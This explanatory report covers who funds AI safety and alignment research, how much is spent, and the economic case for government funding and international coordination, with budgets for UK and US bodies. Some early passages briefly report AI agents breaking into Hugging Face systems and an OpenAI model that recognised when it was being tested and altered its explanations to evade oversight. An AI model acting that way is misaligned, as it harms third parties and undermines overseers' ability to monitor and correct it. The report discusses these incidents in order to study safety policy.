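# Government funding of AI safety and alignment research, and the case for coordinating it internationally

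## What is AI safety and alignment research, and who pays for it?

AI safety research is research on preventing harm from AI systems. It includes mathematical work on how models learn, attempts to break chatbots' safeguards, and work on the security of the models themselves. Alignment research is the part that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Evaluation, another part, is testing what an AI system can do and how it behaves. AI companies, philanthropic foundations and governments pay for almost all of this work, and they differ considerably in what they can offer besides money.

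### What the work looks like

In July 2026, software agents running on OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research, then helped conduct an independent investigation, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Such an investigation is safety research in the broad sense, which doesn't have to involve building or training anything.

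Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero is developing, is an alignment project. One component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden agendas. Another part of the system tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, supports this work through the Alignment Project, a grant fund with money from governments, companies and philanthropies. UK AISI gives the details in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

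One example of evaluation is a test OpenAI ran on two of its own frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The test measured how often a model working on a computer produced a misaligned outcome. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports a rate of 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The lower rate is harder to interpret, however, because Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and in tests of whether it could evade oversight, Astra began to recognise when testers were watching and to alter its explanations.

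### Public goods and private access

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. A published safety method comes close. If LawZero publishes a method for training a trustworthy checking component, a developer in Seoul can use it without taking anything away from a developer in Paris, and LawZero cannot recall the paper or charge for each use. But using the method requires skilled engineers and computing power, which not everyone has, and an inventor can always keep a method secret instead of publishing it.

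A test that depends on private access to a model fails the second half of the definition. Anyone can read OpenAI's 18.8% and 3.4%, but repeating the measurement requires the company's own test and, if the model is unreleased, permission to use it. OpenAI decides who gets access and on what terms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a study comparing what companies and academics publish, notes that monitoring software already makes structured outside access increasingly feasible. According to the study, outside researchers will likely still need legal "safe harbours" that protect them from liability, and without those they will have to rely on partnerships with the companies.

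### What each kind of funder can offer

AI companies have the most resources for this research. They own the frontier models, so their staff can study a system before its release, and they control enormous amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The companies also pay well. Celia Ford reports in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, earns nearly three times as much. Access to the models may attract people even more than the pay does.

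Companies are weak on independence. Ford grants that many employees criticise their companies openly, but she expects some topics to remain off limits for anyone on the payroll. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the views on AI safety are sincere, but that OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial position to defend against cheaper rivals. He was talking about legislation, but the same pressure presumably affects which test results a company chooses to publish.

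Philanthropies can provide money, some of which buys computing power, but they cannot grant access to anyone's model. They can move very quickly. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, took twelve days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Philanthropies' independence depends on where their money comes from. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Astralis, a foundation with British and Swedish arms, refuses money from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a grant-making platform, reports that Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures by default donate the shares they acquire in AI companies to a malaria charity, to keep their funding of AI policy work free of any financial interest.

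Governments do not depend on income from AI models, though they have political and military interests of their own. They can also compel developers to act, which foundations cannot do. In June 2026, according to reports that Transformer summarised, the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, and officials approved early customers one by one. This power does not guarantee research access, since blocking a release does not by itself let a scientist examine the model.

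These categories overlap, because companies also give some of their resources away. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, and in October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power with a stated value of $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia's figure is a valuation of computing time, so it should not be added to cash funding.

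### What they spend

Philanthropic money is the easiest to trace. Manifund lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million for 2025 (two have no figure for that year). Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy and funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for more than half. It says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. For comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017.

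The $1.85 billion overstates what philanthropies will spend this year. Some money is counted twice because one funder on the list gives through another. Moskovitz, for example, also provided $29 million of the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is listed separately. Several entries are targets. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published the list of safety-related grants that it said in June it was finalising. Large grants also cover more than one year. Redwood Research's $70 million is for two years, and the $68 million for the research group Epoch AI is for three. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of one to two billion dollars in new commitments.

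The companies do not publish safety budgets, so there is no comparable figure for them. The nearest substitute is a headcount. The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Mint commissioned the count for its article *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* after the companies declined to supply numbers. Three of them then objected that the count was too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams, which may well be true but is impossible to check. Assuming that each of the 373 costs an employer between $500,000 and $1 million a year, the wage bill would be about $190 million to $370 million. Computing power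 would be an additional expense, and could easily cost more than the wages.

Estimating total government spending requires adding up the budgets of institutes, research councils and defence agencies one at a time, and many of those budgets mix safety with other work. The government grant schemes with stated amounts are small compared with philanthropic ones. The Alignment Project has £27 million, part of it from companies and foundations. AI Forge, a US scheme run by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million each.

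### Why the totals disagree

Even for one funder in one year, the total for AI safety funding depends on what is counted. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for 2025. Its public database shows $324.3 million for its main AI fund, and Manifund gets $409 million by adding a second fund that covers global catastrophic risks more generally.

Counting the people who work on AI safety is no easier than counting the money. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (deathisbad, 2026) describes an attempt to map every safety organisation for the training programme MATS, and mentions one man who held senior positions at four of them. Another organisation on the map trains young researchers in several fields and devotes perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort to AI risk, so it is unclear whether a census should count only that share. In a comment on an earlier census, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a reader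 asked why it included Google DeepMind but not the other leading companies with safety teams, and the author agreed to add more of them to one of the lists.

Estimates of safety funding vary most with whether they include companies that describe their whole business as safety. Safe Superintelligence Inc, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, says that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*), which is four times all the philanthropic funding on Manifund's list. Most people who compile such totals think it right to leave the company out because it is also trying to build the most capable AI in the world, but some of its researchers' work is surely alignment research.

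Definitions differ among scholars too. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, limits the field to identifying, preventing and mitigating unintended behaviour in AI systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a wider category, "responsible AI", which includes fairness, transparency and privacy.

### What share of AI papers concern safety?

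The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the same Georgetown centre, has measured the field by its publications. ETO's *How we define AI safety* uses a deliberately broad definition, covering research on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. This includes work on robustness, explainability and bias, but excludes most work on privacy and public policy. Centre staff first labelled articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them keyword searches, and kept those for which at least 74% of the articles selected concerned safety. It used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

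ETO last stated AI safety's share of AI research as about 2%, in *Still a drop in the bucket*, which counted some 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The current edition covers 2019 to 2024, and ETO's figures imply a share of a little under 3%. *AI safety*, ETO's data page for the field, lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies some two million AI articles overall.

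The rise from 2% to 3% is weak evidence of growth. In the older edition, about 13,500 safety articles, or 30%, had American authors. The newer edition has fewer, even though the only change in the years covered is that 2024, a later year in a growing field, replaces 2018. ETO changed its data on authors' affiliations and its classification of research fields between the editions, which probably explains much of the difference. "Two or three per cent, broadly defined" is a fair summary, but it is a poor guide to spending and leaves out whatever companies do not publish.

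### One grant, for scale

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit under Geoffrey Irving that was then about a month old. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The money pays for researchers at salaries well above academic norms, access to AI models that help with mathematical reasoning, and chips for small and medium experiments. Resolution rules out large training runs. A small part of the base will go to other groups as grants.

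The Alignment Project's total of £27 million, which an international coalition gathered for 60 projects, is about $36 million at $1.33 to the pound. One foundation gave a single new organisation $160 million, more than four times as much, or three times as much if only the base amount is counted. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results, which works out to about $160 million every two hours.

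These amounts measure different things. The Resolution grant is a commitment to a single employer that must pay for everything itself, while many Alignment Project grants go to professors whose universities already provide an office and a salary. The $725 billion is mostly for data centres and chips, which will serve cloud customers, advertising and search for years as well as AI research. Safety researchers rent some of the same machines. The figure excludes researchers' pay, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among the four companies. It would be fairer to compare a company's spending on safety with its spending on making models more capable, but no leading developer publishes both numbers.

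## Why should governments pay for this research, and how much?

Companies and philanthropies already pay for AI safety research, so governments have a reason to add to it only if the others leave valuable work undone. Economists have a standard explanation for why companies would do so, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*: the company that takes a safety measure pays for it, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

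### Why companies may do too little

Suppose a developer could spend $10 million to find a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users. The method would save the developer $6 million in faulty products and lost customers. It would save rival developers, who can read the paper or hire the people who wrote it, another $9 million. Society would save $15 million in total for the $10 million spent, but the developer would lose $4 million, so it would not start the project. Economists call the rivals' $9 million a spillover, a benefit of research to someone who did not pay for it. The developer could keep the method secret to protect its lead, but then the rivals' models would stay as deceptive as before.

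A deceptive model could also cause an accident that harms people who are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, affected a company other than OpenAI. A developer will take such harm into account only to the extent that it expects to pay for it. Bankruptcy also limits its losses, and a large enough accident would cost more than any developer owns.

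Competition adds to the problem. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that without research breakthroughs, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who will take that risk. Developers may also free ride, each waiting for the others to do the research, and countries can do the same.

### Evidence from other industries

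Nobody appears to have measured the returns to AI safety research, but there are good estimates for corporate research in general. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) tried to separate two effects that one company's research has on others. Companies that use similar technology learn from the research and become more productive, while those that sell similar products lose customers to the company that did it. If the loss of customers were the larger effect, companies might be spending too much on research to keep up with each other.

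Their method relies on the fact that companies with similar technology do not always compete. A maker of medical scanners and a maker of telescopes, for example, may patent in the same field but never compete for a customer. The economists measured how close companies were in technology by comparing their patents, and how close they were in the market by comparing the industries in which they sold. Because success may itself lead companies to do more research, the economists used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter the cost of research for reasons outside the company. They found that the gains to other companies clearly outweighed the losses, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the company doing the research.

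Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the earlier analysis with data up to 2015 and 1,985 American companies instead of 705. They estimated a social return of 57.7% and a private return of 13.6%, compared with 55.0% and 20.7% previously. This social return means that an extra dollar of accumulated research raises output across the economy by about 58 cents.

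The median company had $2.345 of output for each dollar of accumulated research. When its own accumulated research rises by 1%, its output rises by 0.015%, and when that of technologically similar companies rises by 1%, its output rises by 0.231%. Adding the two and multiplying by 2.345 gives a social return of 57.7%. For the private return, Lucking and colleagues leave out the benefit to others and add 0.043 for sales won from rivals, which gives 2.345 × 0.058, or 13.6%. So about three quarters of the private return is business taken from competitors, which does not benefit society.

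The estimate assumes that all companies are the same size and equally linked to one another, and it covers only listed companies with patents. A bigger problem for AI is that the results apply to research of every kind, so a government that took them literally would also subsidise work on making AI more capable. The results are strong evidence that companies keep a minor share of the value of their research, but they measure output, so they do not count prevented accidents. The special case for safety research rests on harm to outsiders, and there are no comparable figures for that harm.

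### Would companies do the work anyway?

Customers don't want models that ignore instructions or invent legal cases, so developers have good commercial reasons to fix these faults. This is a fair objection to publicly funding much of what the broadest definitions count as safety research, such as work on ordinary reliability. Some of that work also makes models more capable, which gives companies another reason to pay for it.

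Developers have less commercial motive to fix faults that customers cannot see. Bengio and colleagues point out that more capable systems can produce false but convincing output, and might behave differently when they are being tested. A customer who is convinced by a wrong answer has no reason to complain. Developers also have little commercial motive to prevent rare disasters, because a product can sell well for years before one happens. Public money therefore does the most good where a fault is hard to notice or harms someone other than the buyer, and the least where customers would soon report the fault to the developer.

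### Does public money replace private money?

A company that receives a grant for work it had already planned can spend its own money on something else. Economists call this crowding out. If crowding out were complete, public funding would benefit shareholders without adding any research.

The evidence from other fields is mixed. Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, studied industries across the OECD countries and individual companies in France. Governments may prefer to fund industries that are growing anyway, so the economists used changes in defence research funding, which depend less on an industry's prospects. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6% increase in privately funded research, so public funding drew in private funding rather than crowding it out. Because the percentages apply to different amounts,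 in an industry where government spends $20 million and companies spend $100 million, an extra $2 million of public money would bring in $5 to 6 million of private money.

*Crowding in or crowding out?* (Bajgar and Srholec, 2025) compares companies that narrowly won support from a large Czech subsidy programme with companies that narrowly missed it. Among small and medium-sized companies, each unit of subsidy came with about 2.3 units of additional research spending, while large companies cut their own spending. Access to finance explains much of the difference, since a small company may have a good project but no way to pay for it. Even among the smaller companies, the study found no effect on patents, employment or long-term productivity, so the additional spending did not clearly lead to additional results.

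*The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, a statistical summary of 52 studies, found that on average companies did not reduce their own R&D spending when they received a subsidy, but did not increase it much either.

The Czech result is probably the most useful for AI safety. The leading developers are large and can raise enormous sums, so a subsidy to one of them is likely to replace money it would have spent anyway. This is less likely for a university department or a small non-profit, but the studies cover companies and give no direct evidence about universities and charities. They also don't address whether philanthropies would withdraw if governments began funding the field, which is a real possibility when one funder provides more than half of the philanthropic money. Their withdrawal need not be a loss if they move the money to neglected work.

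### Companies have the models and the talent

These advantages raise the question of what a government could buy that the developers could not do better themselves. Bengio and colleagues, who want much more public spending, admit that it is unclear whether governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate advanced AI.

A company can't provide an independent check on itself. Outsiders need access to do that, and Bengio and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to grant it. External auditors would work on site from the start of a model's development, with the right to inspect its internal workings and to train it further. Most safety researchers have much less access now. Until governments secure this access, they will get the most from funding work that needs no private model, such as mathematics or experiments on models that anyone can download. The objection is right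 about a large part of the field, which is a reason to combine funding with legal powers.

### Could regulation or liability make developers pay instead?

If developers cause the risk, it seems fairer to charge them than taxpayers. Bengio and colleagues favour this too. They would make developers legally responsible for harms they could reasonably foresee, and require them to show in advance that risks stay within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers do. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a strong reason to spend money preventing them.

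Liability deals with harm to outsiders much better than it deals with spillovers, because it gives a developer a reason to make its own model safe but not to share its methods with rivals. It also fails for the worst accidents, because a company cannot pay damages beyond what it owns, and no court would be left to award them after a sufficiently bad catastrophe.

Regulation is also weak because it depends on unfinished research. According to Bengio and colleagues, current evaluations can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability, but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A law that requires developers to prove safety will not achieve much until somebody works out what would count as proof. If that were left to the developers, they would be setting the standard they have to meet.

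Governments can make the industry pay for safety research and still keep that research under public control. Jones (2025) ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. A government could instead require developers to set aside computing power for this research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that devotes 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. More safety research means either worse service for customers now or a delay to better models. Which sacrifice is smaller depends mainly on how much of the computing power customers could use once the capability research had ended.

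In Gan's main scenario, the laboratory takes computing power from customers, mostly early on, and they lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan describes these figures as results of a conditional scenario, not estimates of the real danger. They show how a requirement on developers might work, but the size of the benefit follows directly from the assumptions about how fast safety research reduces risk.

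### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates how much to spend the way governments do for road safety. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley do the same in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on catastrophic risks.

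The value of avoiding a risk is only part of the sum, because spending may not remove it. In Jones's model the risk that remains after spending is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, x is the share of GDP spent each year, and α is how well the spending works. Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives once, after ten years. Jones also assumes that half of this risk is removable and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

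The answer falls quickly when the assumptions become less favourable, as Jones's own variations show:

| Change to the assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
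| Only 20% of the risk is removable instead of 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |

With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk, because even the first dollar spent would bring less than a dollar of benefit. That threshold is uncomfortably close to the 20% in the table, for which the best amount is still 7.2% of GDP. Jones also ran the model ten million times, drawing the value of each main assumption at random from a range. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, and he keeps that conclusion in the version published as a book chapter.

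These results seem to overstate the benefit of spending by a factor of ten, at least in the March 2025 version. The formula appears to compare a benefit measured in years of income with a cost measured in ten-year periods. Under the main assumptions, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. In a country of 340 million people, this saves 850,000 lives on average, worth $8.5 trillion at $10 million each. A year's GDP is about $29 trillion, more than three times as much. Even the first dollars, which do more good than the average dollar, save less than they cost, so the best amount to spend under these assumptions should be zero.

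There is still a case for spending after the units are corrected, but the risk must be ten times higher to justify the same amount. Spending 8.3% of GDP would require a risk of 5% instead of 0.5%. Many researchers think the risk is that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. To justify the same spending, someone who thinks the risk is 1% would need to believe that research is considerably more effective than Jones assumes.

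The weakest part of any such calculation is the estimate of how effective the research would be, because there are no data to base it on. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number is. A government deciding whether to spend another $1 billion might do better to ask what the money would have to achieve. If each life is valued at $10 million, the spending would pay for itself by lowering the chance of everyone in the United States dying by about three in ten million. The best argument for spending more than governments do now is that this reduction is so small. However, it is also far too small to measure, so whether a given programme achieves it will remain a matter of judgement.

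### The proposal to spend a third

A simpler proposal is to fix safety's share of research budgets. In October 2023 scientists from China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In their statement (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023), they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Bengio and colleagues made a similar call in their May 2024 article in *Science*. Six people, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, put their names to both calls, so the two are not independent.

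Neither text derives the fraction from an estimate of risk or of what research could achieve. Bengio and colleagues justify it by the size of the danger and by a wish to make safety spending comparable to spending on capabilities. They contrast the fraction with the 1 to 3% of AI publications that concern safety. A third is best understood as a round number chosen to call for far more spending than now. The spending would also cover more than preventing catastrophe, because their list of research problems includes reducing bias and representing the values of different populations.

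No government or leading developer is known to have adopted the proposal. OpenAI came closest. Gan notes that in 2023, before either call, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems. Without published safety budgets, outsiders could not check whether a developer had reached a third, but safety staff make up only 3.4% of headcount at four leading developers, which suggests that they are far below it. Companies could also raise the figure by relabelling reliability work as safety work.

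A third would be a lot of money for a large developer. A third of OpenAI's estimated research computing bill for 2024 is about $1.7 billion, almost as much as all the philanthropic giving Manifund expects for 2026. For governments, the effect depends on which budget the fraction applies to. A country that spends $30 million a year on AI research would owe $10 million under the rule, however dangerous AI turned out to be.

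### Could the field absorb the money?

One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 150 times Manifund's total. At $1 million per researcher, it would fund 290,000 people, while the four developers had only 373 safety staff between them in the headcount. Nobody could spend that much well next year, and a government that tried would mostly raise the salaries of people already in the field.

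There is some evidence that the field could absorb smaller increases. Bengio and colleagues note that many of the open problems have received comparatively little work, which suggests that good projects are still easy to find. Oversubscribed grant programmes such as the Alignment Project are another sign of spare capacity, although not every rejected application deserved money. But philanthropic commitments have roughly tripled in a year, and much of that money is for work that has barely started, so it is too early to know whether the field has absorbed it. Part of Resolution's grant depends on how hiring goes, so at least one funder has doubts about how fast a new organisation can grow.

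Governments can spend money faster on computing power than on hiring, because experiments on large models are expensive and renting chips doesn't require waiting for researchers to finish their training. But Gan's model, in which computing power steadily produces safety knowledge, probably makes progress look easier than it is. Bengio and colleagues argue that training bigger models will not solve these problems, and that some may need breakthroughs. Evidence from other fields suggests that adding researchers may not speed up progress either. Lucking and colleagues observe that the number of researchers in the United States has grown substantially over time, but productivity growth has not.

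Governments can also commit money without spending it at once. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops one that meets a set standard. Governments pay only when there is a result, so they don't waste money if there are too few researchers to do the work. But the standard is hard to write. A prize for a test that detects deception in a model, for example, requires a way to tell whether the test works, and researchers have not yet solved that problem.

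Speed matters because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk, so Gan's model puts more of the safety effort at the beginning. But that is when the fewest people are available to do the work. The quickest way to add researchers is to recruit people already trained in other fields, as Coefficient Giving is trying to do with mathematicians, since a doctoral student who starts in 2027 will probably finish after 2030.

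## Which public bodies fund safety research, and with what budgets?

The UK gives its AI Security Institute roughly £60 million a year, or about 87p per resident. The United States gives its nearest equivalent at most $10 million a year, or about 3 cents per resident. Both countries also give public money to universities, defence agencies and companies for AI safety research, so these sums are only part of their spending. Who chooses the research and who can see the results depend on how the money reaches its recipients.

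### How public money reaches researchers

A government can show its own researchers things it couldn't show most professors, such as intelligence about how hostile states use AI. Companies may also let officials test models that they would not give to a university. UK AISI, the best-known government institute of this kind, tests the most powerful models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But government researchers work for ministers, who can change what they study or stop them from publishing.

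UK AISI also funds outside researchers. Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* describes its first grant scheme, a £5 million fund for work on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure. A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, succeeded that fund. Grants reach people who would never join the civil service, and academics who receive them normally publish their findings.

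Research councils leave the choice of topic mostly to scientists, who propose projects that panels of other scientists rank. This protects research from ministers' preferences, but it tends to be slow, and it makes spending on safety hard to find in the accounts. UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the British research councils, plans to spend £1.6 billion directly on AI over four years, more than on any other single area. If safety's share of this money matched its share of AI papers (a little under 3%), it would receive about £12 million a year. That is only a guess, since councils don't set their spending by the share of papers.

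Mission agencies, such as DARPA in the United States and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in the UK, hire programme managers for a few years at a time. Each manager sets a technical goal, picks the teams and can stop funding a team that is not making progress. A manager can therefore back an unusual idea that a panel would reject, but can also be wrong, and a successor may have no interest in the subject.

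Governments can also pay for research as customers. Under the UK's £180 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Programme, small companies win contracts to develop technology for problems that the public sector has described. The Treasury includes AI security and assurance (checking that a system does what its seller claims) among these problems, but the first two contracts have little to do with safety research. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, the start-up Arondite will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and Doubleword will try to make the state's computing cheaper. The companies keep the intellectual property, so a company that invented a safety method could charge other developers to use it. This makes procurement a poor way to produce a public good, although it may work well for buying a finished tool.

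Finally, a government can provide computing power. The UK is expanding its AI Research Resource, a set of public computers for researchers, twentyfold with money from a £2 billion allocation for AI. The US National AI Research Resource has been a pilot programme since 2024, and in June 2026 a House committee voted 29–0 for a bill to establish it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, fears that advanced AI research will otherwise happen only behind closed doors at large companies. His concern applies strongly to safety research, but if these computers are open to every AI researcher, most of their computing time will go to other subjects unless somebody reserves a share for safety.

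### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no separate legal existence. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It describes its work as researching what advanced AI can do and its effects, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks.

The government gave the institute £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* includes this sum in the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, of which it is about 12%. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year, or about $80 million. An Associated Press report of November 2026 also implies a budget of about $80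 million, since it put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

The government added £120 million to the institute's funding in the Budget of October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money will pay for testing and research, including the development of technical standards. It gives no years for the £120 million, although it says that £23 million for a separate institute on the economics of AI will last three years. If the £120 million were spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027–28, it would raise the institute's budget to about £100 million a year. Over a longer period, the annual increase would be much smaller.

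The Budget's other AI security money mostly pays for defending the country, and little of it would make AI models safer. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK counts more than £415 million for AI security, of which UK AISI's £120 million is 29%. The largest item is £165 million for biosecurity, which includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million to strengthen surveillance and develop medical countermeasures. Another £60 million will build AI tools for cyber defence, and £70 million will pay for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These projects may save lives if someone misuses AI, but they would not help a developer tell whether a model is deceptive.

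One of the Budget's smaller items, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, is closer to safety research (Professional Security, 2026). The unit will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, and its findings about how systems fail in practice could be valuable to researchers if it publishes them. The same report lists £154 million for strengthening cyber defences. That total may include some of the projects already mentioned, so adding it to techUK's figure could count some money twice.

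The timing probably explains the emphasis on defence. The Treasury announced the package on 24 October, two days after governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Ministers presented the money as protection against cyber and biological threats. Such protection is easier to justify to voters than mathematical work on alignment, but presenting the money this way may also push UK AISI towards threats in the news.

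OpenAI and Anthropic are giving the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Like Nvidia's computing time, the credits are assigned a monetary value but add no public cash. They also make part of the government's security work depend on companies whose products another part of the government tests.

ARIA has much more money than UK AISI, but most of it goes to other sciences. Its first budget was £800 million over five years, and in the 2025 Spending Review the government promised it at least £1 billion for the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). Its main AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, started in 2024 with £59 million, about 7% of the first budget.

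Safeguarded AI aims to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. Suppose the system is to help run an electricity grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise description of what must not happen, such as a blackout in a hospital. The AI proposes an action together with a proof that, if the model of the grid is right, the chance of such a blackout stays below a set limit. A second program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so this program can be simple enough for people to understand.

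The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the grid is. Engineers understand grids well, but nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how a million people will react to a chatbot, so the approach suits narrow technical uses better than general ones. A mission agency is still well placed to fund this sort of project, because the idea is unusual, the teams need to work towards one design, and a company would see little profit in it for years.

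### The United States

The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Other agencies also adopted the term. NIST's web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), lists the agency's work as research, testing and standards. NIST last revised the page on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord.

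Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal year 2026. According to Almeida (2026), in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, this was part of $55 million for AI at NIST, with the other $45 million going to AI research more generally. The breakdown is not very reliable, because the article appeared on a grant-software company's website and assigns some of the $45 million to the AI Safety Institute, a name the centre had already dropped. Even the full $55 million is less than UK AISI's annual budget.

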